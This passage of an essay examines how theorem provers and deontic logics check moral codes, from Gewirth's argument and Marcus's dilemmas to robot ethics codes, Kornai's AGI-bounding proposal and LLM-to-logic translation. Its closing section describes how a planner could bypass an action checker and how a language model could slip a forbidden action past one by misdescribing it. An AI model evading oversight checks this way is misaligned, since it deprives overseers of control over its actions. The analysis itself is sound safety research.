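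The main limitation of the method is its principle of charity. The user assumes that the argument's conclusion follows and discards any version in which it doesn't. This makes sense for someone who wants to understand an argument, but it means the method will hardly ever show that an argument is invalid, because the user keeps adding premises until the proof works. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the goodness axiom to Gewirth's argument in much the same way, and that axiom supplies the step that Williams rejects.

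A partial remedy is to formalize critics' objections too. The method also covers networks of arguments, in which a formalization is acceptable only if the arguments attack and support one another as intended. A version of Gewirth's argument would then need a premise that Williams's objection contradicts, and readers could see that they would have to accept this premise.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller concede that no program can check axioms against what an author tacitly meant. They call that meaning a "moving target", because authors change their minds when they see what their claims imply.

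Their final version of Lowe's argument shows why a person should also inspect the models Nitpick finds. Nitpick's model has one being and two worlds, and neither world is accessible from itself or the other. The being isn't abstract at either world, yet "Some being is necessarily abstract" is true in this model, only because there are no accessible worlds. A sensible model also exists, in which one abstract being depends on one concrete being, but Nitpick has no criterion for choosing it over the other.

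### An abhorrent code with a model

Even a perfectly translated theory can be consistent and terrible. Consider a code with two rules:

- Every member of the tribe ought to beat every outsider.
- It ought to be that nobody beats a member.

Let Ann be a member and Bob an outsider. Ann leaves Bob alone in the first of two worlds and beats him in the second, and nobody beats Ann in either. If the second world is the only ideal world relative to each of the two, both rules are true at both worlds, so the code is consistent.

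This is the doctor's two-world model with "beats Bob" in place of "stays", so "ought" hasn't collapsed into "is". The model includes a member and an outsider, so the rules aren't vacuous either, and the only wrongdoing in it is that Ann spares Bob.

We can build such codes from any consistent theory by replacing a predicate such as "helps" with its negation throughout. The new theory is also consistent, because any model of the old one becomes a model of the new one when we reinterpret "helps" to hold exactly where it did not before.

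A natural reply is that we should test a moral theory together with known facts and moral judgments. The facts rule out some reversals. For example, a theory about John Doe needs the fact that killing gently is killing, and reversing "kills" turns this into the falsehood that killing gently is not killing. Adding the judgment that Ann ought not to beat Bob makes the tribe's code inconsistent in standard deontic logic (SDL). Nobody who accepts SDL can consistently hold both the code and the judgment, but a defender of the tribe will reject the judgment.

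Gewirth hoped to prevent this standoff by showing that the defender contradicts herself merely by acting for a purpose. If he was right, consistency would be enough to rule out the tribe's moral code. But a program can find the contradiction only after someone adds Gewirth's premises to that code, and the defender can reject those too.

### Williams on real conflicts

Some philosophers would keep a moral theory that produces a contradiction, even though a contradiction looks more decisive than a model. In his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*, Bernard Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs can't both be true has a reason to drop one, but she has no such reason when two of her desires can't both be satisfied, and she may regret the one she gives up. Williams thought moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire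 in this respect.

His example is Agamemnon, who can sail against Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter to a goddess. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, sets out how such a case leads to a contradiction:

1. As a commander, Agamemnon ought to further the expedition.
2. As a father, he ought to spare his daughter.
3. He can't do both.
4. Two duties add up to a duty to do both things (agglomeration). So he ought to do both.
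5. "Ought" implies "can". So it is not the case that he ought to do both.

Williams rejected agglomeration, the principle that if someone ought to do each of two things, they ought to do both. He argued that people in Agamemnon's position think they ought to do *each* thing but don't think they ought to do both.

But ordinary reasoning needs agglomeration. In an example by John Horty, Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and he ought not to fight. He should conclude that he ought to perform alternative service, but he must combine the two duties to reach that conclusion. Beirlaen therefore keeps agglomeration for duties that a person can fulfil together, much as Carmo and Jones did when they weakened condition 5(c).

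This restriction doesn't seem to be enough. Smith's inference also uses the rule that whatever a duty logically entails is also a duty. By that rule, since Agamemnon ought to spare his daughter, he ought to spare her or kill the seer who demanded the sacrifice. He could kill the seer and still further the expedition, so Beirlaen's rule gives him a combined duty to further the expedition and either spare his daughter or kill the seer. He can't spare her while furthering the expedition, so he can fulfil the combined duty only by killing the seer, who had nothing to do with either of the original duties. Beirlaen leaves the logic's exact axioms for later work, and they would have to block this inference.

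### Marcus on obeyable rules

Marcus instead proposed a weaker definition of consistency, under which rules are consistent if people can obey all of them in some possible world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus*, she was opposing the common view that a moral code is inconsistent if its rules conflict in any possible situation. Hardly any code is consistent by that standard, because even a single rule can produce a conflict when someone owes the same thing to two people and can give it to only one.

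When the rules contain no "ought", a model finder searches for just such a world. Take her example of a promise to return weapons to someone who now plans to hurt innocent people:

- If you promised to return the weapons, you return them (p → r).
- If the owner plans to hurt innocent people, you don't return them (h → ¬r).

Four of the eight possible situations satisfy both rules. In one, you promised, the owner is harmless, and you return the weapons. The code is therefore consistent, because consistency requires only one situation that satisfies both rules, and it need not be the actual one. But p and h are not both true in any of the four, so if you have promised and the owner does plan to hurt people, you will break a rule whatever you do. As with the doctor's rules about walking out, the dilemma shows up only when you add p and h as facts.

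Marcus's definition can be too lenient with conditional rules. "If you make a promise, keep it" and "if you make a promise, break it" are both easy to obey in a world without promises. A better test would require circumstances in which each rule applies to someone and nobody breaks any. The two rules about promises fail this test, because anyone who makes a promise must break one of them. The weapons code passes, because one owner can be harmless and have a promise while another is dangerous and has none.

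The stricter test also fits a distinction Williams made. He was interested only in conflicts that the facts create and set aside views that nobody could act on in any possible world. His example of such views was a man who thinks that he ought not to take part in any blood sport and that he ought to go foxhunting.

If the rules do contain "ought", the weapons code contradicts the facts in SDL, because you would have both a duty to return the weapons and a duty not to return them. In 1996 Marcus rejected D, the principle that causes this contradiction, as false to the facts of moral dilemmas. She also rejected the rule that produces agglomeration. In her view the unfulfilled duty remains in force, so someone who rightly keeps the weapons has still broken a promise and should feel guilty. She valued this guilt because it moves people to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer dilemmas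 arise.

Philippa Foot criticized Marcus's view of guilt. Fives (2024) similarly objects that Williams needs a further argument to show why people should regret not acting on a defeated reason. But the logical point doesn't depend on these feelings, since the weapons code can be obeyed in some circumstances and not in others whether or not guilt is appropriate.

How serious a dilemma is for an ethical theory depends on whether the theory rules out conflicts between duties. Kantians expect that duties never conflict, so a single real dilemma would refute their theory. A theory without that commitment can survive a dilemma, although its guidance in that case is incomplete.

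### Tracing a contradiction to its source

When a prover derives "False" from a formalized theory, the fault may lie in the logic, in the translation or in the theory itself. A researcher can narrow it down in four steps:

1. **Shrink the set.** Remove one axiom and test the rest. If they are still contradictory, leave the axiom out for good. If they have a model, put it back. Do this once for every axiom, and include the definitions and the conditions on the logic, such as seriality.
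2. **Change the logic.** Test the surviving sentences in other logics that a defender of the theory could accept.
3. **Check the translation.** Put each surviving axiom back into ordinary language and ask whether the theory's author would accept it. Try other readings of the same sentence, for example with the "ought" in a different place.
4. **Separate rules from facts.** If the rules have a suitable model without the facts, the contradiction may only be a dilemma.

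The doctor example shows the first step most clearly. She had four contradictory rules: (1) she tells the patient or the relatives, (2) if she tells the relatives, she tells the patient, (3) if she tells the patient, she stays, and (4) she doesn't stay. Suppose the family asks her not to tell the patient, and she adds this as rule 5.

If we try removing the rules in order, we have to keep rules 1 and 2, can discard 3 and 4, and have to keep 5. The remaining three rules contradict one another, but any two of them have a model. If we start with rule 5 instead, we can discard it because the original four rules are already contradictory. All four are needed for the contradiction, so the procedure stops there. The procedure always finds a contradictory set with no superfluous rules, but we may have to try several orders to find the smallest one.

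The two sets also show which repairs would work. Ignoring the family's request removes only the first contradiction, while giving up rule 1 or rule 2 removes both.

For Chisholm's puzzle in standard deontic logic (SDL), the procedure leaves all four sentences and seriality as possible sources of the inconsistency. System E passes the tests for the same puzzle, so the fault probably lies in SDL. Adding one clause to a definition removes the contradiction in Gödel's ontological argument, but changing the conditions on accessibility doesn't.

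A weak enough logic removes any contradiction. Making a theory consistent by changing the logic therefore counts in its favour only if the new logic still proves what the theory is supposed to imply and doesn't prove absurdities. The data-protection norms have a model in Carmo–Jones logic partly because that logic tolerates conflicting duties.

The tools may also find neither a model nor a contradiction after a researcher removes an axiom. She then has to keep the axiom, so the final set may be larger than necessary. Even a minimal set shows only that at least one of its axioms must be dropped. With rules 1, 2 and 5, somebody still has to decide whether the family's request matters more than the patient's claim to be told.

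## What does this kind of checking offer machine ethics?

Someone developing a moral theory can use a prover to find which rules conflict, and then has to choose between them. A robot on a hospital ward may have to act before anyone has made that choice. Engineers could use a prover to check a robot's code of conduct before building it in, to let the robot reason from those rules while it works, or to explain the robot's decisions by showing people the proofs.

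### Checking a code before building it in

The proposal goes back to *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic* (Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello 2005), which appeared in the same AAAI symposium proceedings as Powers's *Deontological Machine Ethics*. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello 2006) described the method in general terms. People choose an ethical code and translate it from English into a deontic logic. They add general facts, such as how moments of time are ordered, and local ones, such as a hospital's floor plan. The robot may perform an action only if there is a proof that the action is permissible. It must also do whatever is obligatory, except when there are ties or conflicts among actions.

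If a robot may do only what it can prove permissible, checking its code for consistency is essential, because an inconsistent code proves that every action is permissible. A code that is too weak can stop the robot from acting at all, as would happen with Singh's version of Kant, which can't prove any avoidable act permissible. If we reverse the rule and let the robot do whatever it can't prove forbidden, a code too weak to prove anything forbidden allows every action, while an inconsistent code allows none because it proves them all forbidden.

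Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, checked a small example from the 2006 paper with the prover Hyper. One surgery robot can end a patient's life support, and another can delay the delivery of pain medication. There are four possible codes:

- **J:** the first robot ought to end life support.
- **J\*:** J holds, and the second robot ought to delay the medication.
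- **O:** the second robot ought not to delay the medication.
- **O\*:** O holds, and the first robot ought not to end life support.

In the best outcome, neither robot acts. To test O\*, Furbach and colleagues combined it with the claim that some other outcome is permitted. Hyper showed in about 2.6 seconds that the combination has no model. They report that only O\* guarantees the best outcome.

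They ask whether this outcome "will come to pass" under O\*. But they used standard deontic logic (SDL), in which people and robots can break their obligations, so the proof shows only that the best outcome *ought* to come about. The engineers still have to make sure the robots obey.

An inconsistent code would also pass this test. If J and O\* both hold, the first robot ought to end life support and ought not to, so there is no model, whichever outcome we ask about. By this test, both the best outcome and the worst would then count as guaranteed. Checking the whole file for consistency wouldn't help, because each code appears in the form "if this code holds, then…", and the file has a model in which none of them holds. We have to check that there is a model in which the chosen code holds. O\* has one, since both robots can refrain from acting.

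### Reasoning from the code at run time

A robot that has to find proofs while it works needs a richer logic. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, illustrate this with the doctrine of double effect, which can permit harm as a side effect but not as a means to something good. To apply the doctrine, the robot must reason about what it believes and intends when it acts. It also needs a measure of how good each outcome is and a ranking of acts from forbidden to obligatory, and the paper assumes that somebody has supplied both.

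The deontic cognitive event calculus has operators for attitudes such as belief. The simplest way to automate it would be to treat "believes" as an ordinary first-order predicate, but this can produce contradictions. Suppose a robot believes that the patient in bed 4 is in pain, but doesn't know that this patient is Ann. A first-order prover may swap one name for the other and derive that the robot believes Ann is in pain, which it doesn't. Another approach is to describe all the rules of the calculus inside first-order logic, which is accurate but can be slow.

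Govindarajulu and colleagues instead use a technique they call shadowing. Suppose the robot believes that the patient is in pain, and believes that if she is, it ought to give her medication. To prove that it has the goal of giving medication, the program works as follows:

1. It replaces each formula about beliefs, duties or goals with a single letter, so the prover can't look inside and swap names. Here the premises become p and q, and the goal becomes g.
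2. It asks a first-order prover to derive g from p and q, which fails.
3. It applies the logic's own rules to the original formulas. One rule says that if an agent believes it has a conditional duty and believes the condition, it has the corresponding goal. This adds the formula behind g to the premises.
4. It tries the first-order prover again, and now g is one of the premises.

The loop ends when it finds a proof or has no new formulas to add, but it may never stop. The first-order prover can also search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. A robot therefore needs a time limit and a rule for what to do when time runs out. Govindarajulu and colleagues give no timings, and they leave it to future work to prove that the method finds all the right proofs and no wrong ones.

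The rule in step 3 is also a form of unrestricted factual detachment. If a robot in John Doe's position believes that it is going to kill someone and that it ought to kill gently if it kills at all, it acquires the goal of killing gently. In the simplified logic, no rule requires goals to be compatible. A robot could have the goals of staying with a patient and of leaving her, and a search for contradictions would not detect the conflict.

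### Explaining a verdict by its proof

Bringsjord and colleagues wanted human overseers to be able to read the robot's proofs in ordinary English, so they recommended natural deduction, in which one makes assumptions and draws conclusions from them much as mathematicians do. Many automatic provers use resolution instead, but the group thought almost no one could understand its proofs.

A readable proof lists the premises behind a verdict, so a nurse who disagrees knows which ones to dispute. It can also show that a verdict was reached for the wrong reasons. For example, the premises of Singh's proof against lying don't include the convention of trust, so a reader can see that the proof isn't Kant's argument.

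But the proof explains only why the verdict follows from the code. If a neural network suggested the action, the proof doesn't explain why it did. Benzmüller and colleagues accept this limitation in LogiKEy. Their proposed checker evaluates a planner's suggestions regardless of how the planner produced them.

### Kornai's proposal

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) made a more ambitious proposal, to bind a general AI to morality by turning Gewirth's argument into a formally verified proof. The proof would constrain the AI in the same way that a theorem prevents any machine, however intelligent, from squaring the circle with ruler and compass. Gewirth's argument is supposed to apply to anything that acts for purposes and can reason, whatever its goals. Kornai explicitly makes the proposal conditional on the argument being shown to be conclusive.

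Kornai wanted a theorem because he thought only mathematics could make the safeguard reliable enough. Mass extinctions happen about once in 10⁸ years, and he assumed that a processor performs at most 10⁵⁶ operations a year. To be no more dangerous than nature, an AI could therefore fail at most once in 10⁶⁴ operations. (He derived the 10⁵⁶ from the Planck time, but one operation per Planck time comes to only about 10⁵¹ a year, so the limit should be nearer one failure in 10⁵⁹ operations. This correction doesn't undermine his argument.) The best physical measurements are accurate to about 12 digits, which is far too few for such a guarantee.

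The comparison with squaring the circle fails, however, because a theorem of geometry limits what a machine can do, while Gewirth's principle concerns what it ought to do. A machine could accept a proof of the principle and still act against it. In the logic that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used, something is ideally obligatory only if someone could violate it, so a proof that nobody ought to interfere with Ann's freedom also proves that somebody could interfere with it.

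Kornai saw part of this problem. He described the pain of self-contradiction as "relatively mild" and noted that people live with it all the time. He answered that more rational machines would restrain the others. To support this, he hoped to prove a "son of Lindström" theorem, named after a classic result about the strength of logics. Under this theorem, no deductive system could be stronger than the one that proves Gewirth's principle without proving the principle too. Machines that rejected the principle would then be weaker reasoners and would lose out.

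I doubt such a theorem exists. In SDL, no consistent set of facts implies a duty that isn't already a logical truth. A machine that reasons in SDL could therefore be given all of mathematics and physics without Gewirth's principle and still reach the same conclusions about the world. Kornai himself called this part of the proposal speculative.

The existing proof doesn't meet Kornai's condition either. He wanted to derive the principle without any further axioms, but the encoded argument depends on several, including the goodness axiom, which an AI can reject without contradicting itself. In 2023, Kornai and colleagues credited Fuenmayor and Benzmüller with accomplishing the formalization he had called for. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller more cautiously called their work a "first step for further assessment of Kornai's claim", which seems right.

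Even a sound proof would protect only those the machine recognizes as agents. An AI could accept the principle and still classify humans as automata, as people have done to their enemies. Kornai raised this difficulty and suggested building in the ability to detect agents, or proving that every agent ought to have this ability. The 2023 paper proposes experiments in a sandbox where an AI can act only by producing proofs, but much of that work was still being planned.

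### Language models as translators

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues expected machines to be unable to work directly with natural language "for the foreseeable future". Language models now translate ordinary text into logic, and provers check the result.

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, from January 2026, reports an experiment on how the choice of logic affects this process. The researchers wrote or adapted 103 test cases, 47 of them about bioethics. Each has some premises, a conclusion, and an explanation that is supposed to connect them. A language model translates all three into Isabelle, which checks that the premises are consistent and then looks for a proof. If it finds none, the language model rewrites the explanation and tries again, up to three times. These are the results with GPT-4o, a model that was already old by then:

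| Logic | Cases proved | Average rewrites | Average time (successful cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 41 (40%) | 0.83 | 104 s |
| Standard deontic logic (SDL) | 80 (78%) | 0.60 | 59 s |
| System E | 53 (51%) | 0.64 | 65 s |
| Carmo–Jones logic | 77 (75%) | 0.71 | 50 s |

An early DeepSeek model scored 43% with first-order logic, 77% with standard deontic logic (SDL) and 61% with Carmo–Jones logic. First-order logic did best on common-sense cases but poorly on cases about duties, partly because SDL already contains principles such as "what is obligatory is permitted", which a first-order theory has to add as axioms.

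A high score doesn't mean that the moral verdicts are correct, and the researchers don't claim it does. In one case, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that you ought to give it. Only Carmo–Jones logic led to a proof of this conclusion. The language model completed the proof by adding the assumption that when a refusal is not autonomous, the duty to give life-saving treatment takes precedence. This assumption is reasonable, but it already answers the moral question the case was about.

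A good control would be to give the system the opposite conclusion, that you ought *not* to give the treatment, and see whether it can rewrite the explanation until that conclusion is provable too. It would also help to know how many of the 77 proofs in Carmo–Jones logic rely on the logic's explosion after a broken duty, since the consistency check doesn't exclude such proofs.

### Formal Raising

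In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose using explicit ethical properties throughout an AI's development. Each property has a priority: 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 50 for truthfulness, and 40 for privacy. Yes-or-no flags record which properties each possible action violates. The program compares two actions at the highest priority where they differ and ranks the one with fewer violations there higher. If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth endangers a life and lying doesn't, so the program ranks the lie higher. The truthfulness rule needs no exception for such cases. If two actions violate the same properties, the program reports that it can't rank one above the other.

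These properties can't contradict one another, because the comparison always produces a preference or a tie. A consistency check would therefore find no contradiction, but the published rules have unwelcome consequences that are easy to derive. Suppose that telling the truth endangers a thousand people and lying endangers one. Both actions violate the property of protecting life, which is either violated or not, so they tie at that level. If they also tie on serious harm, the program compares them on truthfulness and prefers telling the truth, which endangers the thousand.

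Drechsler and Plump also make non-discrimination a "hard" property, which overrides all ordinary ones. They illustrate this with a choice between discriminating and causing a minor inconvenience. The printed code would return the same verdict if the alternative were endangering somebody's life.

Drechsler and Plump suggest thresholds and measures of risk as later refinements, which could fix the case of the thousand people. For now, the demonstrator is a short C program with flags that people set by hand. They also describe how its verdicts could become training examples for a language model, but they didn't train one.

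### Formalization has become cheap

When Kornai made his proposal, formalizing a long argument took years. He reported that 15 people, many of them part-time, had spent six years formalizing a 255-page proof about finite groups. He also noted that nobody had yet formalized Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about as long.

In August 2026, Claude produced a machine-checked proof of the theorem in about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

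Formalization can also expose hidden assumptions, which matter especially in ethics. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a repost of a *Fortune* story, reports that a verification system from the company Axiom Math flagged an assumption that the economist Robert Aumann had stated but never proved in a 1976 theorem. An economist who had taught the theorem dozens of times consulted colleagues, who thought the point made sense.

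Gewirth's full argument takes up 380 pages, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded a six-step summary of it. At the current pace, AI agents could attempt the whole book, including his replies to objections, and try several rival readings of each step. People would then have to read all the axioms and definitions with care, because those are the disputed claims in a moral theory. Mathematicians mostly avoid this difficulty. To learn what the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem establishes, they only have to read one short statement and the definitions behind it.

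The checkers aren't perfect either. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security company Trail of Bits found in Lean. The bug made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem, short enough to fit in a screenshot, and affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The developers have patched it, and it does not show that the long proof is wrong. But the error rate of proof assistants is clearly far higher than one in 10⁶⁴ operations.

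### What governs a language model

Developers of the leading AI models write guidance in ordinary language and train the models to follow it, rather than having them derive their actions from axioms. In one such method, constitutional AI, developers use a written list of principles to generate critiques, revisions and preferences, from which the model learns. As Drechsler and Plump point out, such training can make bad behaviour rare without ruling it out. So even if someone proved that a model's guiding document was consistent, the model might still not follow it.

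Checking the document could still be useful. Drechsler and Plump suggest that a language model translate policy documents into formal properties, that provers and similar tools check these for consistency and redundancy, and that human experts approve the result. They have not yet tried this. Suppose a document tells an AI to answer users' questions truthfully and fully, and to keep a client company's instructions confidential. The two rules are consistent, because there is a model in which no user ever asks about the instructions. A better check would look for a model in which a user does ask and the AI follows both rules. If there is none, the document's writers need to decide what the AI should do in that case, and they can also use the case to test how the trained AI behaves.

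The formal code could have more direct control if a checker, as in LogiKEy, blocked any action by the language model that the code forbids. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* that such control will be "dangerously brittle" unless it is built into the operating system. Otherwise, a planner could bypass the checker.

Wherever the checker is placed, somebody has to describe each action in the code's vocabulary. It is easy to detect when an action deletes a patient's file, but not when it manipulates the patient. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a formally correct verdict may be wrong if the description is wrong. A language model could write the descriptions, but if the same model proposed the action, it could get a forbidden action past the checker by misdescribing it.
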